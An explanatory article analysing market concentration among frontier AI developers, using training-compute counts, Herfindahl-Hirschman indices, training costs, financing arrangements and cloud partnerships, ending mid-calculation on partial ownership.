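# Market concentration among frontier AI developers, measured by training compute

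## What counts of high-compute developers show

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train AI models using at or near the most training compute of their time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose databases supply most of the public figures on training compute. Few organisations have trained models at that scale, which raises the question of whether frontier AI is an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each must take the others' reactions into account.

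Economists usually start on such a question by measuring concentration, most often with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 is equivalent to four equal firms and 500 to twenty. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that US antitrust agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, compared with 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms can win share fairly and because the figure means little if the analyst has defined the market incorrectly.

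Training compute is a practical measure of a market, though an odd one, since customers buy answers and code rather than FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that whoever runs the data centre may be able to verify it. The report still advises against using it alone. Text and video models need very different amounts, better algorithms keep changing what a given amount can achieve, and developers have been shifting compute from training models to running them. Regulators use it anyway. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and much of the counting of high-compute developers starts from that threshold.

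### Twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP

In mid-2025, Epoch AI made the fullest public count, listing 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for such training runs. It then searched leaderboards, including two Chinese ones, for models that scored as well as the weakest models already known to be above that threshold.

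Where a developer had published enough detail, Epoch calculated training compute directly, from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Many developers had not, and for most of their language models Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is public, and read off the compute that matched the undocumented model's score. It then took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch hid the known figures one at a time and tried to recover them, and it missed by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). Errors of this size can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, but the benchmark method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, which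 is over. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, and Epoch included them because of how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had. Another 22 models were probably under the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

Measuring concentration among firms requires counting developers rather than models. The 33 models come from 12 developers: eight from OpenAI, six from Google, five from Anthropic, two each from Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and Z.ai, and one each from Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection have no model estimated above 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small downward correction to the estimates would remove all three from the count.

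If the threshold is raised to 10^26 FLOP, only two developers remain: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude estimate is labeled "speculative", which in Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models* means it could be off by a factor of up to 30 in either direction. OpenAI falls below the threshold because its largest model with an estimate, GPT-4.5, is at 6.4 × 10^25.

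Some developers on the list no longer compete at the frontier. Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Its two models remain on the list because past releases are not removed. A year after the hires, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) still cited Inflection as one of the newcomers that had joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier.

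DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is the opposite case because it competes but is missing from the count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) described open-weight models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, as "not too far behind in quality". None of DeepSeek's models is among the 33, and its newer flagship may fall short as well. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version has 49 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses on any one piece of text. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). For about 32 trillion tokens of training text, that is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The largest known run is some fifty times bigger. A count based on a compute threshold can therefore leave out a rival that customers are free to choose,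 which is a serious fault in a measure of competition.

xAI ranks first by training compute, because its Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But in 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A count of developers includes xAI and Anthropic as two independent rivals, even though Anthropic now rents computing capacity from xAI.

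### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, falls further behind the frontier over time. That level is about half the compute used to train GPT-4 and a fiftieth of that used to train Grok 4. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a threshold set at the frontier falls to a tenth of it in about 17 months. Developers who cross the threshold late therefore needed much less compute relative to the leaders than those who crossed it early. Developers stay in the count once they cross, so the count has to rise as others reach the threshold, even if the same few labs stay in front.

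A moving threshold is set relative to the largest training run so far, usually at one tenth of its compute. The largest run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is Grok-3, which puts the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only five of the twelve developers meet it: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Google and Meta do so by a small margin. Meta qualifies through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time, and Google through Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023, although Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro have no compute estimates and may well have used more.

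Kumar and Manning forecast both kinds of count. They projected the world's total AI compute forward at about 4.1 times a year and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then spread that compute over models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. These are their median results:

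| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, total to date | Models above 10^26 FLOP, total to date | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

Part of the contrast is an artefact, because the totals accumulate while the last column restarts each January, but a contrast remains when only new models are counted. In the median estimates, about 22 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest hardly changes. The uncertainty is wide, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 for the number near the top in 2028. Past years look similar, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

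Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows the same split. It covers "notable" models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used or otherwise important. Its median scenario has about 30 such models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, but only 11 within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030. The same forecast can therefore suggest a crowded industry or a concentrated one, depending on which count is quoted. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run, Epoch expects 3 if only one or two developers keep up the spending, and 56 if AI development turns out to be lucrative and widely distributed.

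The moving threshold requires knowing the size of the largest training run. If a lab has made a much larger run without disclosing it, the true count is smaller than the published one. The threshold also depends on the leaders continuing to scale, and they paused in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) than GPT-4.5. The Epoch analyst Josh You told the publication that no new 10^27 FLOP run was likely before 2027. During such a pause, more developers reach the threshold and the count rises, without any lasting change in who can afford the next increase in scale.

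### The largest run's share of all training compute

Kumar and Manning also use a measure that needs no threshold, the "largest model share", which is the fraction of a year's training compute for all recorded models that went into the largest one. They read it as a rough gauge of concentration. If the largest run took 50% of the year's training compute, at most two developers can have trained at that scale, while a 5% share would leave room for twenty.

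Concentration does not fall steadily in the shares Kumar and Manning quote, which are 78% in 2018, 46% in 2020 (GPT-3), 15% in 2022, 37% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2023 figure is for Gemini Ultra, which they put at 5 × 10^25 FLOP out of a total of 1.35 × 10^26. They set 2018 aside as an outlier and describe the remaining values, which range from 10% to 46%, as fairly evenly spread. Their forecast nevertheless leans towards low shares because it assumes that more developers will reach the largest scales, so it is not evidence that they will.

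A more fundamental problem, which Kumar and Manning acknowledge in a footnote, is that the measure describes training runs and supports conclusions about developers only if no developer makes more than one run at the top scale. Ten equal runs by one company would give a largest model share of 10%, the same as ten runs by ten companies. This is a practical concern because the 2025 list includes eight OpenAI models.

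Epoch AI also claims that concentration is falling. Since 2010, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run has grown 11% a year, while the total number of notable models has grown 20% a year. From this, Epoch concludes that "compute is slightly less concentrated in the largest training runs over time". If anything, those growth rates support the opposite conclusion, because they mean that the share of notable models near the top shrinks by 7 or 8% a year. Epoch's optimistic scenario confirms this reading, since it holds that share steady at 18% and Epoch presents it as the case in which compute becomes less concentrated.

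Elsewhere in the same work, the total grows at 18% a year for notable models with known compute, or 12% for all notable models excluding variants of existing models. At 12%, the fraction would barely change. The absolute number of models near the top has risen, which is some evidence of broadening, but Epoch AI calls the trend weak and gives the historical median as three a year. It also found no clear trend in how training compute is spread across models of different sizes. Concentration among training runs therefore appears to have shown no clear direction since 2010.

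### An index for five labs

Extending any of these series to late 2026 is hard. Developers have published fewer training details in recent years, and in May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged having limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models beyond early 2025. Better figures exist for something broader, the total computing capacity that each leading lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five labs in December 2025, and an HHI follows from them directly:

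| Developer | Capacity, million H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 (1.251–2.185) | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 (1.008–2.549) | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 (0.842–1.717) | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 (0.606–1.638) | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.615 (0.551–0.700) | 10.0% | 101 |
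| Total | 6.127 | 100% | about 2,220 |

The result is the same as for a market of 4.5 equal-sized firms. It is above the 1,800 threshold but below the old threshold of 2,500.

These figures cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users) together, not training alone. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. If OpenAI resembles the companies in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most of the research and training half goes to experiments. That would leave less than a quarter of its compute for the runs that a training-compute count includes. A lab with many users could therefore have a large share in the table and a modest training run. The intervals for Google and Meta are so wide because nobody outside those companies knows exactly how they divide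 their chips between frontier AI and work such as recommending adverts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The capacities show that a 10^25 FLOP threshold now does little to distinguish the leaders. Even SpaceXAI's fleet, the smallest of the five, would perform 10^25 operations in about nine hours if all of it ran at a quarter of its rated 8-bit speed.

The index of 2,220 depends partly on how many developers are counted. Five firms can never score below 2,000, even with equal shares, so any five-firm market exceeds the 1,800 threshold for "highly concentrated". The index would fall below 1,800 if the market also included many small frontier labs that together used about 680,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than SpaceXAI alone. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and ByteDance are candidates for inclusion, and Epoch AI adds that it knows little about the scale of Microsoft's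 and Amazon's own frontier efforts.

Concentration is low if the market is defined as all AI computing. Epoch AI estimates the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use. The five labs hold 38% of that total, and their squared shares add up to about 325 points. With a two-quarter lag, the total is 12 million and the five contribute about 580 points. Other users would add to the index, but if none of them is larger than SpaceXAI, it stays below 600 on the 16 million total. However, this wider market includes recommendation systems, image generators and companies running other people's models, and few of those could train a rival to GPT-4's successors. The low index is therefore evidence that the five labs do not control the supply of chips in use, but it does not establish whether they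 face competitors in frontier models.

The shares have also changed since that December. Moving Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with all else equal, would raise the five-lab index to about 2,360. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so the gap between the two has probably narrowed.

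Akimitsu counts model releases and gets a very different developer index for 2025, around 490, which is equivalent to about twenty equal developers. The sample has 164 "frontier" models, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. That is more than ten times as many as Kumar and Manning expected within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Each release counts equally, regardless of how much compute its training used. The result depends largely on the choice of sample. With the same equal weighting, the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP give an index of about 1,370, equivalent to about seven equal developers.

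*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports an even lower index for AI models, 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual 10,000-point scale. The index counts business relationships, so a small supply contract weighs as much as a huge one, and the paper says that weighting by revenue would probably raise the figure. Both low indices show that many organisations take part in making AI models. The capacity figures are better evidence on the narrower question of who could train the next model at the largest scale, because they at least reflect how much capacity each lab has.

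## Rising training costs as a barrier to entry

The most common explanation for the small number of frontier developers is that training has become too expensive for newcomers. Economists call such a cost a barrier to entry, meaning an obstacle that newcomers face and that protects established firms from challenge. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, applied the term to exponentially growing training costs and argued that they force start-ups to cooperate with large technology companies. Set out in premises, the argument is:

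1. To offer one of the best models, a developer needs training compute close to that of the largest run.
2. The cost of such a run rises faster than most firms can raise money.
3. The developer pays this cost before it sells anything and cannot recover it on leaving the market (a sunk cost), while serving one more customer is cheap.
4. A developer therefore needs a large share of the market to break even, and only a few can have one.

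### Korinek and Vipra's version

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish the large fixed cost of training a general model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each use, and the low cost of running it. This cost structure produces economies of scale, because the average cost per customer falls as customers are added. It also produces economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, which spreads the training cost over many products. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which Korinek and Vipra call "a growing force towards natural monopoly". A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more.

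The words "of a given size" matter because the market is growing too. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge this and say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will rise faster. They also acknowledge that competition was fierce when they wrote. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers. On a given request, OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-place model, from Anthropic.

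Seven months earlier, in a draft of the same work titled *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a much more divided field, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind far ahead. They expected a two-tier market in which a few well-funded labs would have some market power at the top and many firms would compete to sell less capable models. They said it was unclear whether newcomers such as xAI could catch the leaders, and by November xAI ranked third.

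Rising training costs could still concentrate the market despite fierce competition. Korinek and Vipra report that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and a lab that charges only that much cannot recover its training costs. They point out that many digital platforms also began with rapid entry and years of losses, until a shake-out left one or a few firms.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

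Older estimates have training costs growing two to three times a year. Korinek and Vipra use 3.1 times, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 3.6. A later Epoch AI series, which starts in 2016 and counts hardware costs only in proportion to the share of the hardware's life used up by training, gives 2.4 times. The costs themselves are less certain than their growth rate. Korinek and Vipra's April draft cites an Epoch estimate of $630 million for Google's Gemini, of which about three quarters, or some $470 million, was for compute. Their November version cites an Epoch figure of $130 million for Gemini Ultra's compute.

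Newer figures cover all of a lab's compute spending, including the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure.

Smaller developers work with far less. Epoch AI compiled these figures for 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai:

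| Developer | Period in 2025 | Revenue | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | full year | $4,500m | $4,100m | $2,700m |
| MiniMax | first nine months | $53m | $142m | $38m |
| Z.ai | first half | $27m | $183m | $9m |

MiniMax's annualized spending on research and training compute was about $190 million, and Z.ai's was about $370 million. Anthropic spent roughly 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. Z.ai still had two models on the mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so its budget was enough to cross a fixed threshold. This fits the two-tier market described in Korinek and Vipra's draft, in which the barrier to entry protects only the top tier.

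The cost of a final training run understates the barrier to entry because labs first train many smaller models to find out which designs, data and settings work, and some of those experiments fail. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to such work. If that held for Anthropic in 2025, its final runs cost less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent. A newcomer that budgeted only for the final runs would then need more than twice as much money to match Anthropic's work.

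A newcomer can skip some experiments by learning from published results, but Korinek and Vipra note that labs have shared less since ChatGPT's release in 2022. A newcomer also has to hire experienced researchers, often from leading labs and at a premium. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts research staff, excluding their equity, at 22–33% of development costs and energy at only 2–7%.

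### How many firms the market can support

A simple calculation shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier AI, and half of that remains after the cost of serving them. Each developer has fixed costs of $10 billion, and all have equal shares. New firms enter until there is no profit left:

number of firms = (revenue × margin) / fixed cost per firm = ($100bn × 0.5) / $10bn = 5

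If revenue doubles to $200 billion, ten firms can break even. If fixed costs double as well, to $20 billion, the number stays at five.

The margin is the weak point of this calculation because it would probably fall as firms entered. In the example above, a fall from 50% to 20% would cut the number of firms from five to two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe an extreme case in which one factory could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone built a second factory, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is like this, mainly because followers can cheaply match a leading model about six months later.

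The economist John Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs, set out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explains why fixed costs rise with revenue in some industries but not in others. In some industries, technology sets the fixed cost. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size, and a larger market has room for more plants. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, because a better or better-known product wins customers. Firms spend more in larger markets because winning customers there is worth more.

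Suppose one of the five developers could win an extra 5% of the market by spending another $4 billion on training. If the market's total revenue is $100 billion, that share brings in $5 billion, or $2.5 billion after the cost of serving customers, so the spending does not pay. If total revenue is $200 billion, the share brings in $5 billion after that cost, and the spending does pay. The other developers then have to match it or lose customers. Once they all have, nobody has gained any share, but each has fixed costs of $14 billion, and the market can support seven firms rather than ten. Further rounds of spending could bring the number back to five. This depends on customers switching readily to the better model. If they do not, extra spending wins little, and more firms can enter as the market grows.

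Recent figures partly support Sutton's account. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and its compute budget roughly tripled too. Anthropic's costs, however, have grown more slowly than its sales. In 2025 its research and training compute alone equalled 91% of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. All its compute that quarter, including compute for serving customers, cost less than 60% of that.

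Anthropic's case suggests that the market can grow faster than the fixed costs, which would leave room for more developers. But a newcomer benefits only if it can win some of the revenue, and China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The $100 billion in the example is close to the current combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but $10 billion is probably too low for the fixed costs. If OpenAI again uses about half its compute for research and training, as it did in 2025, they will take $25 billion of its 2026 budget, and the formula then gives two firms. This estimate leaves out revenue earned by Google and others and assumes that developers must break even now. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of other businesses, and investors have been willing to cover losses in the hope of a much larger market later.

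### Entry and finance

xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer can still get in. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model was among the top three 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra take this to show that the market is contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people can spend such amounts, so xAI's entry is weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

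xAI's deal to rent data centres to Anthropic casts doubt on the premise that the costs are sunk, because Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The money xAI spent on experiments and training runs is gone, but its chips still earn an income. While computing capacity is scarce, a developer that falls behind can recover much of what it spent on hardware, which makes entry less of a gamble.

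Raising the money may also be easier than the argument assumes. Anthropic announced an expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the expansion drew on nearly $50 billion of debt that Anthropic did not have to borrow itself. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders.

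If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from the sale, has also promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that supported debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. The lower rate saves $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Epoch treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders with that promise are also repaid first. A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google providing support if Fluidstack, which will rent the centres and supply Anthropic, fails to pay its rent.

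Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its study is good evidence that a leading lab can spend far more than it earns, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could. Anthropic already had billions in revenue and suppliers who would gain from its growth, yet most of the chip debt still relied on Broadcom's promise. The lenders plan to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

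Some investors back several labs, which helps challengers. Korinek and Vipra list the chipmaker Nvidia as an investor in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral, and the software company Salesforce as an investor in Anthropic and Mistral. In October 2024, OpenAI asked investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. Shared investors can also weaken competition, because someone who owns part of two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other.

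### Exits and the leaders' share of compute

Several start-ups gave up in 2024. Inflection made a deal with Microsoft that included a $650 million licence, Adept made a similar deal with Amazon, and Character.ai made one with Google. Korinek and Vipra think the start-ups' realisation that fewer developers could survive "seems to have played an important role" in these exits. They infer this from the timing and form of the deals, but a start-up can also fail because few people want its product. Still, the start-ups gave up while demand was growing quickly, as would be expected if rising training costs were a barrier.

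Epoch AI's projection of computing capacity also favours the argument. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

The two labs would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Newcomers would have to compete for the rest and would probably pay more for it. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and thinks the two labs' demand is the most likely cause. Compute costs have hurt even Anthropic, which went from a profit in the second quarter to an operating loss in the third partly because of $5 billion in short-term compute.

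Epoch calls the projection a naive illustration, and the growth it describes cannot continue for long. Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from around $1 trillion. The supply of chips is also growing quickly. The total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

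### Who would survive a bust

All of this assumes that investment in AI continues. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroads consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. AI may consolidate in the same way because, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the largest technology companies can afford to lose money for longer than anyone else.

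Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, argues that an AI crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply, as the collapse of the fibre-optic boom did at the turn of the century. Cheap data centres might let new developers enter the market, provided the new owners rented to anyone.

AI shares fell in autumn 2026. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, the US senator Adam Schiff (2026) took "the turmoil around Nvidia" as a reminder that a downturn in the industry could destabilise the American economy. So far only prices have fallen, which does not test Wheeler's argument about what happens when weaker firms run out of money. Epoch's findings on finance are now less secure, because they date from August, before the fall. Government rescue also looks uncertain, since Schiff argues that Congress should rule out bailing out AI companies or their investors.

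A bust could leave firms other than today's leading labs dominant. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so a long fall in revenue could make it one of the firms for sale. Its financing contracts already let its suppliers take over some of the capacity. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the chip lease or arrange a sale. If Fluidstack defaults, Google, which has its own frontier lab, can take over the lease at one of the data centres, Lake Mariner in New York.

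## Dependence on cloud companies and the findings of competition authorities

A count of developers treats Anthropic and Google as separate competitors, although Google owns some of the chips that Anthropic uses and 13.4% of the company itself. A count merges three things that can come apart: using computing capacity, owning it, and controlling the firm that uses it. For the five labs in the index above, they divide as follows:

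| Developer | Main owners of the capacity it uses | Who controls the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX | Its founders and a trust |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, plus Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX |

Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. Google had about four million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, around two and a half times what DeepMind used, and it rents much of the rest to outside customers. A concentration index based on ownership would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely and put Google far ahead.

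### How a cloud partnership works

In a cloud partnership, a cloud company supplies computing capacity to an AI developer, often with investment and sales rights. Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google work like this:

1. The cloud company invests. Amazon has put in about $18 billion, and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion alongside Anthropic's share offering in November 2026.
2. The lab promises to spend money on the investor's cloud. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, even if it leaves the capacity unused.
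3. The cloud company sells the lab's models to its own customers and keeps a fee. Between January and September 2026, such sales made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue, compared with 11% in 2023.

These figures come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Critics call such deals circular because the investor's money comes back to it as cloud revenue. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes such loops as a possible sign of either a self-sustaining industry or an attempt to inflate market value. Amazon's $18 billion could pay for only about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so most of the money has to come from customers and other investors.

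Epoch AI estimated that cloud companies keep 20–40% of the revenue from the Claude models they sell. If that still holds, their fees come to 9–18% of all Anthropic's revenue. The true figure is probably near the top of that range. Lichtenberg reports that the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase alone is about 17% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Zinner (2026) gives for the same period in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

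Some of the investment in Anthropic depends on its performance. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The debt carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance rather than paying in cash.

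### Microsoft and OpenAI after April 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud supplier. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity. In October 2025, it gave up that right too but kept a stake of roughly 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would remain its primary cloud partner and that its products would still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but that OpenAI can now sell them through any cloud company. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*.

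Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. It now pays nothing on these sales, which can compete directly with OpenAI's own sales to businesses. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

### More suppliers, the same few owners

Both labs have added suppliers. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and it had deals with Amazon and Google before the April renegotiation, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Anthropic added Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. The SpaceX deals, signed between May and October 2026, give Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

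When a lab has more suppliers, no single one can easily cut it off. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Adding the Amazon, Google and SpaceX figures brings the total to about $397 billion, of which the largest supplier accounts for 31%. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that moves work between different makers' chips, which makes switching easier.

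But all four of these suppliers develop competing models. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners may put their own computing needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and may use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Adding suppliers protects Anthropic against a dispute with one of them, but protects it less against a general shortage of computing in which each supplier wants the chips for itself.

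Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts about $300 billion of contracts each for Oracle and Microsoft and $248 billion for Amazon. Those three companies hold over half the value of the signed AI computing contracts in its tally, which counts some contracts at their maximum value.

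Long contracts make it harder for developers to leave their cloud suppliers. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

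Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on cloud companies through its Anthropic Direct programme, in which it leases data centres from partners that secure the land and power. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It still relies on familiar companies to finance this infrastructure. Forlini lists Broadcom, Google and Amazon as the largest sources, with up to $77 billion between them.

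Outsiders cannot trace all of these links. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus.

### Partial ownership in the concentration index

The five-lab HHI of about 2,220 treats every lab as independent. If Anthropic counts as part of Google, their shares of 25.8% and 19.4% combine, and the index rises by twice their product:

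2 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 1,000

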